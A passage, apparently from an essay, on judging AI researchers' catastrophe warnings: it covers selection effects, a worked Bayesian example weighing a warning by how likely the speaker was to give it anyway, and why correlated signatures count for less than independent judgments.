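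Those who speak out are also unusual, in that Christiano, Irving and Hubinger all specialise in AI safety, a career that appeals to people who already think AI is dangerous. This can explain why their estimates are high, but not why an individual's estimate has gone up. Selective attention may matter more for those increases, because safety researchers who become more frightened make the news more often than those who become a little less worried, like the six participants in the 2023 study.

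How much a warning should count therefore depends on how likely the person was to give it anyway. Suppose a listener puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. She thinks a certain safety researcher would be 90% likely to warn of a catastrophe if one were coming and 60% likely if it weren't. Hearing the warning multiplies her odds by 1.5 and raises her estimate to 14%. If the warning came instead from a researcher who had long dismissed the danger, and she put those probabilities at 30% and 10%, her odds would triple and her estimate would rise to 25%. By this reasoning, Hinton's change of mind in 2023 was more informative than another warning from somebody who had been worried for years.

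A thousand signatures on a statement are weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments. *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by people who work at a few companies, use many of the same models and talk to one another. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. If researchers raise their estimates partly because colleagues have raised theirs, a single surprising result can lead to many warnings that add no new evidence.
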